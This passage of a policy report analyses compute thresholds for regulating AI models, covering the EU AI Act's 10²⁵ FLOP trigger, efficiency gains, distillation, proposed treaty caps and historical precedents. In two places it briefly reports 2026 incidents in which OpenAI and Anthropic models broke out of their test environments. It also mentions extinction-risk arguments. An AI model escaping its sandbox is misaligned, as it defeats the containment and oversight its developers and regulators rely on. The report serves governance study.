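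None of these figures measures how many models carry legal duties. Kumar and Manning note that the EU does not regulate models offered only in China, for example, and that it was unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose models. But companies that modify existing models may also have duties. The database also misses many smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and only 156 of them met its definition of notable.

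Whether this drift is a fault depends on the threshold's purpose. If 10²⁵ was meant to pick out the few most advanced models, it does so less well each year. If it was meant to pick out models above a certain level of danger, it may be right that it covers more of them over time, because a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2023 can still do so when a hundred others can too. Regulators could then keep the threshold but would need more staff. The counterargument is that society adapts. Once software companies have used a model to find and fix the weaknesses it can exploit, the hundredth model with the same skills adds less risk than the first.

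If the EU had raised its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in April 2025, the number of models above it would have returned to the same level in less than two years. About 30 models were above 10²⁵ at that time, and Epoch AI expected about 30 to be above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027.

A threshold could instead move with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That is far steadier than under a fixed threshold, but models could drop out of coverage without becoming any less capable. If the largest run were 5 × 10²⁶, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. A new run of 5 × 10²⁷ would raise the threshold to 5 × 10²⁶, and most of the models previously covered would drop out. A company planning a run near the threshold also could not be sure of its duties,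 since they would depend on what its rivals trained.

### The same capability needs less computation

Researchers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently, through better designs, better data and better training methods. If these gains reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years

computation needed = original computation / *g*ᵗ.

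If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP will take 10²⁵ / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, after three years. A company could then train a model as capable as those the EU had in mind and stay well below the threshold.

Nobody knows the rate at all precisely. Barnett gives a published range of 3 to 60 times a year, and the difference compounds quickly:

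| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²² |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues studied how well language models predicted text and found that the computation needed for a given accuracy had halved about every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, near the bottom of the range. Aaron Scher produced the highest estimate in 2025 by measuring how much computation later models needed to match the test scores of earlier ones.

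The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train the first model that scores 50 on some test. A year later, a typical new model with that score takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the one that uses the least compute, which learned partly from a larger model's answers, takes 5 × 10²³. Researchers will report a threefold gain if they track typical models and a twentyfold gain if they track the one that used the least compute. That model may also be worse at things the test leaves out, in which case the twentyfold figure compares models that are not equally capable. Much of the data on training compute is also guesswork, and an error of a factor of two at each end can change the result by up to a factor of four.

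The highest rate is hard to believe for general ability over several years. At 60 times a year, the compute needed to train a rough equal of the best models of 2023 from scratch would have fallen to 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations by 2026. A single modern chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second could perform that many in about 32 hours. The figure may still be right for particular skills or short periods. For a regulator who wants to know when the first small company could reach a dangerous capability, the route that needs the least compute also matters more than the typical one.

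This drift is a reason to lower the threshold, even though the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. To keep pace with threefold efficiency gains each year, the EU would have had to lower its number to roughly 3.7 × 10²³ by the end of 2026. Hundreds of models would then face the strictest duties, since more than 300 had probably passed the slightly lower mark of 10²³ by May 2025. If the EU instead raises the number to keep the list short, increasingly capable models will fall below it.

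A treaty cap would face only downward pressure. Barnett writes that states would have to lower a cap once a catastrophically dangerous model could be trained beneath it, and that controls on computation would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train such a model. The plan therefore also restricts research, to slow the progress that lets dangerous models be trained with less computation. Barnett thinks some such restriction would be needed for any restraint lasting more than a few months. Enforcing it would be difficult. States might track researchers and interview them regularly about their work, but this would do little good if AI systems could do the research.

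### Computation outside the count

A training-compute threshold does not count the computation a model uses when it runs. Companies can make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, as "reasoning" models do, without adding to the training total. Two models trained with the same computation can therefore differ widely in what they achieve. This already complicates estimates of training computation. Epoch AI does not base its estimates for reasoning models on test scores, because the relationship between scores and training computation may be different for these models.

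According to Barnett, this problem would be limited if dangerous results required a great deal of computation at the time of use, because only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those under the proposed treaty.

With *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability without repeating its training, so the computation used to train the smaller model is a weaker guide to what it can do. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that distillation, fine-tuning and specialized small models may quickly make training computation a poor proxy for risk. In principle, the AI Act partly addresses this by counting the computation used to generate artificial training data, but a regulator still has to find out where a company's data came from.

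### The record of revision in the EU

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do so by *delegated act*, a measure it adopts itself under powers the law gives it. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect without a new law. The procedure resembles tacit acceptance in shipping, except that the Commission can begin without a vote of governments. Under California's law, a state department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature would have to make the change.

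Pressure to use the EU procedure began before the duties applied. In January 2025, DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model that seemed to rival leading models at a fraction of their cost. That spring, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached the frontier with less computation. He said the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with direct measures of capability, but did not say whether it should go up or down.

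In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments on 18 September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

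By February 2026, a delegated act on the threshold was "tentatively scheduled for 2026", according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). The Commission had meanwhile postponed its work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal document cited by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. Those criteria could have made the threshold matter less. In April, with enforcement four months away, the Commission had still not committed to an update.

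The EU did amend the AI Act that summer, which shows that it could act quickly on other parts of the law. The amending regulation, dated 8 July, took effect on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select staff. The rules for general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties, kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review.

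The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold since then. A scientific panel whose tasks include warning of systemic risks took office in June 2026 and could advise on the threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel discussed model evaluations and dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control on 23 November, but it does not mention the threshold. The summary of that month's meeting of member governments in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, does not mention it either. The Commission and the panel have been busy questioning OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents in which the companies' models broke out of their test environments. Both companies would be covered whether the threshold was 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

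Several non-profit groups have raised a more basic problem in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about how much computation the companies used.

The delay has left companies planning models just above 10²⁵ unsure whether the strictest duties will apply to them for long. Three years of growth at 4.6 times a year would make the largest training run almost 100 times bigger than it was when negotiators chose the threshold. Even if the Commission adopted a new threshold before the end of December 2026, it would normally take effect only in March 2027, after the period for objections.

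## How compute thresholds compare with limits that held and limits that failed

On the six features used to score the eight older limits, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP looks most like the export thresholds for computers, which failed. A treaty cap on training would work differently, so the table scores one separately, using the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run above 10²² FLOP.

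| Feature | EU reporting trigger | Proposed treaty cap |
|---|---|---|
| Stable link | No: the same capability takes less computation each year | No: the same, though limits on research might slow the change |
| Direct measure | No: operations stand in for what a model can do | No: the same |
| Independent observation | No: companies report their own totals | Planned: inspectors would monitor large groups of chips |
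| Easy revision | Yes: the Commission can change it without a new law | Partly: an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it |
| All relevant parties | Mostly: it covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU | Not yet: it would need the United States, China and nearly everyone else |
| Affordable compliance | Mostly: a company may still train and sell the model | No: developers would lose a main way of improving their models |

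The main difference between the EU trigger and the computer thresholds is that the trigger costs less to comply with. Their similarity is a reason to suspect that the trigger will turn out the same way, but eight older cases are too few to support a forecast.

The unit itself is sound, since an operation means the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2023. When a company counts operations from its hardware, as the EU's guidelines allow, the uncertain part is *utilization*, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies this method with utilization estimated from smaller training runs. The estimates range from 0.35 in one stage of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, to 0.85 in continued pre-training. Suppose a company runs 1,000 chips with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 days.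 It would report 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations if it assumed a utilization of 0.56, but the true total would be 1.8 × 10²⁴ if utilization was 0.35. An error of 60% matters to a company near the threshold, but a threshold's meaning changes by more than that in a year, even at the slowest published rate of progress.

Checking the compute count is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of verifying what companies report. Cloud providers do keep billing records of chip use, so regulators could improve verification without changing the threshold.

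### How far the precedents carry over

Training thresholds become outdated, as the computer thresholds did, but they don't share the loophole of linking many small machines, because the count covers all the operations in a run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four other ways around them that earlier researchers had identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. AI is also harder to limit in one respect, because the computing speed needed for weapons calculations stayed about the same, whereas the computation needed to train a dangerous AI model keeps falling.

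Scher and colleagues cite START I and the Washington Naval Treaty as precedents for a cap below what countries already have. They add that a precedent shows a measure is feasible, not that it will be effective. Chips resemble warheads in that inspectors can count them, and the United States and China lead in AI much as two countries led in nuclear weapons. But a warhead is about as destructive now as it was in 1991. If warheads had become three times as powerful every year, a fixed limit of 1,550 would after three years have allowed the equivalent of

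1,550 × 3³ = 41,850

of the original ones. A fixed cap on training would loosen at least that fast unless the treaty's research restrictions worked. Inspectors would also have far more to find than 700 missiles and bombers, because the draft requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Another of their precedents is the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. It did not enter into force until 1990, after the two governments agreed on better ways to measure an explosion.

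The ozone treaty is a better precedent for revising a numeric limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes an expert panel that would adjust a cap whenever a model matched earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less computation. Ozone panels had an easier task, since the chemistry they studied did not change and the phase-out could end at zero. An AI panel would have to keep re-estimating a rate of progress that published studies put between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Producers of ozone-depleting gases also had substitutes to sell, a difference that matters a great deal for a cap but little for a reporting trigger, which takes nothing off the market.

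Regulators could also announce stricter numbers years ahead, as the ship-engine tiers did. A law could, for instance, divide the AI threshold by three every January. Companies would know their future duties, but the schedule would be wrong if progress was faster or slower than expected. The engine rules could set dates in advance because engineers had a good idea of what catalysts could do.

The engine rules also had two loopholes with close parallels in AI. First, shipyards laid keels early so that new ships would count as old. Scher and colleagues guard against the equivalent by treating any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, which has a tighter cap of 10²³. Second, the engine test did not cover the low loads at which ships approach ports. Training thresholds, including the draft treaty's cap, similarly leave out the computation a model uses once people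 are working with it.

### Two pressures on one number

Most of the older limits needed to move in one direction. The airline cap had to rise because of inflation, and the CFC limits had to fall because of new evidence on ozone. With AI, the growing number of models is a reason to raise the compute threshold, while more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

The two aims soon require very different thresholds. By Epoch AI's forecast, keeping the EU's list at about 30 models between April 2025 and the start of 2027 would have meant raising the threshold to about 10²⁶. Keeping pace with threefold yearly efficiency gains over the same period would have meant lowering it to about 1.5 × 10²⁴, less than a sixtieth of the first figure.

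*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that efficiency gains can be an argument for a higher threshold, because they make models of a given capability affordable to start-ups and universities, which may struggle with the paperwork. Cheaper chips have also doubled the computation a dollar buys about every two years, so more developers can afford to pass a fixed threshold and face that burden. But cheaper computation doesn't make a model trained with 10²⁵ operations any safer, so Heim and Koessler warn that a regulator who raises the threshold to spare small developers is accepting more risk.

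A regulator can ease the conflict by setting two thresholds, such as a low one that triggers a short notification and a high one that triggers full testing. The EU already has a basic tier starting at about 10²³ FLOP, though its duties concern documentation and copyright more than danger. Two thresholds do not remove the conflict, because models in the lower tier will eventually have capabilities that called for full testing in 2025.

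### Why errors cost more under a cap

If a reporting trigger is too low, a company has to test and document a model unnecessarily, though under the EU's rules it can argue for an exemption. If the trigger is too high, the regulator may miss a dangerous model. The regulator can lower the trigger for later models, but a developer that has already published the missed model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall them.

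Governments can later raise a cap that is too low, though the useful work it prevented will have been delayed. If the cap is too high, somebody may train a catastrophically dangerous model, which Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse because no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

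How strict a cap should be depends on how likely the disaster is. Suppose a cap that is too strict forgoes 100 units of benefit, while one that is too loose carries some chance of losing 10,000. The strict cap is better if that chance is above 1%. Two people who agree about every property of FLOP as a unit can therefore still want very different caps if they disagree about the chance of disaster.

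This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Heim and Koessler think stricter duties should have higher thresholds, so that those duties affect fewer developers. Scher and colleagues would ban training starting at a tenth of the compute at which the EU begins to require safety tests. They believe superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) could cause human extinction, and that nobody knows how much training would produce it.

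They also say that their numbers are guesses, and other authors have guessed very differently. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposals whose bans begin anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. By contrast, the highest proposal for the first Antarctic whaling quota was only a third above the lowest.

### The arguments of 2024

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that fixed thresholds work for quantities that hardly change, such as babies' birth weights, and will probably fail for AI. Hooker's main evidence was that small models kept overtaking large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Hooker also objected that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number.

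Comparing parameters exaggerates the saving in computation, because Meta trained its small model on much more text. Llama-3 8B learned from about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B from 3.5 trillion, so

Llama-3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The newer model had less than a twentieth as many parameters as the older one but used about a fifth as much computation. That drop in computation is still large for two models released about seven months apart, and it supports Hooker's point about drift.

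Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should only pick out models for closer examination, and tests should then be used to decide which safeguards each model needs. Training computation suits that role because companies know it in advance, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and it is hard to reduce without making the model worse. Capability tests have none of these advantages. They come after training has started, companies can game them, and they can hardly prove that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Heim and Koessler compare the threshold with an EU rule that makes online platforms assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users, a number that triggers scrutiny but isn't meant to mark the point where a platform becomes dangerous.

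Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* added that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* countered that thresholds give companies one more reason to find ways of using less computation. This effect is probably small, because a company that halves its computing bill already saves far more than the cost of a safety report.

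Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, accept compute thresholds as a filter but would add to them. They discuss several tiers of duties, capability tests as another way to bring a model under the rules, and a safety buffer. The buffer allows for techniques applied after pre-training, which can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. If regulators worry about what a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can do, and later techniques can match the effect of ten times more compute, they should set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

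Supporters of a treaty want more than a filter. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposed an international agency that could lower the limit to offset better algorithms. The best argument for a cap is that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so a rule that applies before training has to limit an input. The research restrictions in the draft by Scher and colleagues are meant to stabilize the link between compute and capability, whereas the other proposals would keep adjusting the limit as that link changes. None of the older limits came with such restrictions. If governments could enforce them, a cap could last much longer than its score suggests.

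### What has happened since

Training thresholds overlook the computation a model uses when it runs, as Hooker warned. Adding it to the count would be difficult, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, because a company's duties would then depend on how each customer used the model. The benefit of extra computation at that stage is also limited, since a model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model could make repeated attempts.

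Another of Hooker's worries, that thresholds would be merely decorative, has not come true. In 2024 the American threshold covered no known model. Regulators now have the opposite problem, because the list of covered models grows every year.

Heim and Koessler's general case for compute thresholds has held up better than their advice on what to count. They recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training, and at most about 14% for a large model. That changed with reasoning models such as Grok 4, for which xAI's launch slides in July 2025 showed reinforcement learning using about as much computation as pre-training. Counting only pre-training would miss about half of such a model's total. Heim and Koessler called it impractical to count later stages, as the EU's rule does, but that now looks like the better choice.

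Later evidence has weakened the case for a fixed cap much more than the case for a first filter. Either threshold would have picked out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke out of their test environments in 2026. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because regulators and journalists watch those companies most closely, and a similar incident at a small developer might never have become public. Ansari, who is critical of relying on training computation, still considers thresholds a useful first screen, though not sufficient on their own.

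### Remedies and their records

| Remedy | A case that supports it | A case that warns against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Ozone: a review planned for 1992 led to an earlier phase-out | Whaling: a vote every season left the quota too high |
| Delegated revision | Ozone: adjustments took effect without ratification | Computer exports: officials kept changing the number but not what it measured |
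| Indexing | Airline liability since 1999, which follows consumer prices | Airline liability before that, which followed gold |
| Sunset date | Coffee: exporters renegotiated their quotas for about 25 years | New START: the limit expired with no replacement |
| Capability test | New START: inspectors counted actual warheads instead of assuming a number | Ship engines: the official test left out low loads |
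| Developer-size test | Ozone: countries that used little of the gases had ten more years | Computer exports: many small machines did the work of a large one |

A scheduled review would be the easiest of these to add. The AI Act sets no date for updating its threshold. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey in which every US agency said that periodic reviews had improved its rules at least some of the time. Agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators check the threshold every couple of months, which seems too often for companies that plan training runs well ahead. A yearly check with several months' notice would be more practical.

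Delegating the power to revise a limit helps only if the official in charge uses it. The EU's experience shows that a quick procedure can go unused, so it works best with a fixed review date.

Indexing is attractive because the threshold changes without anyone having to decide on each update. Hooker proposes covering the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on several measures rather than computation alone. As with a threshold tied to the largest training run, companies would not know their duties in advance, and models could drop out of coverage without becoming any safer. Using the previous year's cut-off would solve only the first problem.

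*Effective compute* comes closer to an inflation index. It adjusts a model's training compute for better algorithms, so that a law could refer to "10²⁵ operations at 2023 efficiency". But researchers do not agree on how to measure algorithmic progress the way statisticians largely agree on how to measure consumer prices. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using effective compute for now, and that still seems right.

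A sunset date on a reporting trigger would force lawmakers to reconsider the rule, but the rule could lapse while they argue. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a riskier kind of expiry. The head of its technical body could lower the cap at once in an emergency, but the old cap would return after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to the change. One government could therefore undo an urgent correction by doing nothing, much as deadlock ended the rule that spread out krill fishing. If the lower cap stayed until both governments voted to raise it, deadlock would keep the stricter limit in place. Governments might be less willing to sign such a treaty, though, because one official could lower the cap and either government could then block its return.

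Capability tests work well as a second stage after a reporting trigger, but they cannot replace a cap because a dangerous model must already exist before anyone can test it.

Tests of developer size reduce the burden on small companies but can worsen a threshold's drift. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million in 2024, so the cost test would have raised the effective threshold to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ that year. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every 2.1 years, the threshold would have reached about 2.9 × 10²⁶ in 2026 without any official decision. A revenue test, like the one in California's current law, avoids that drift, but a small company with a very capable model would have fewer duties.
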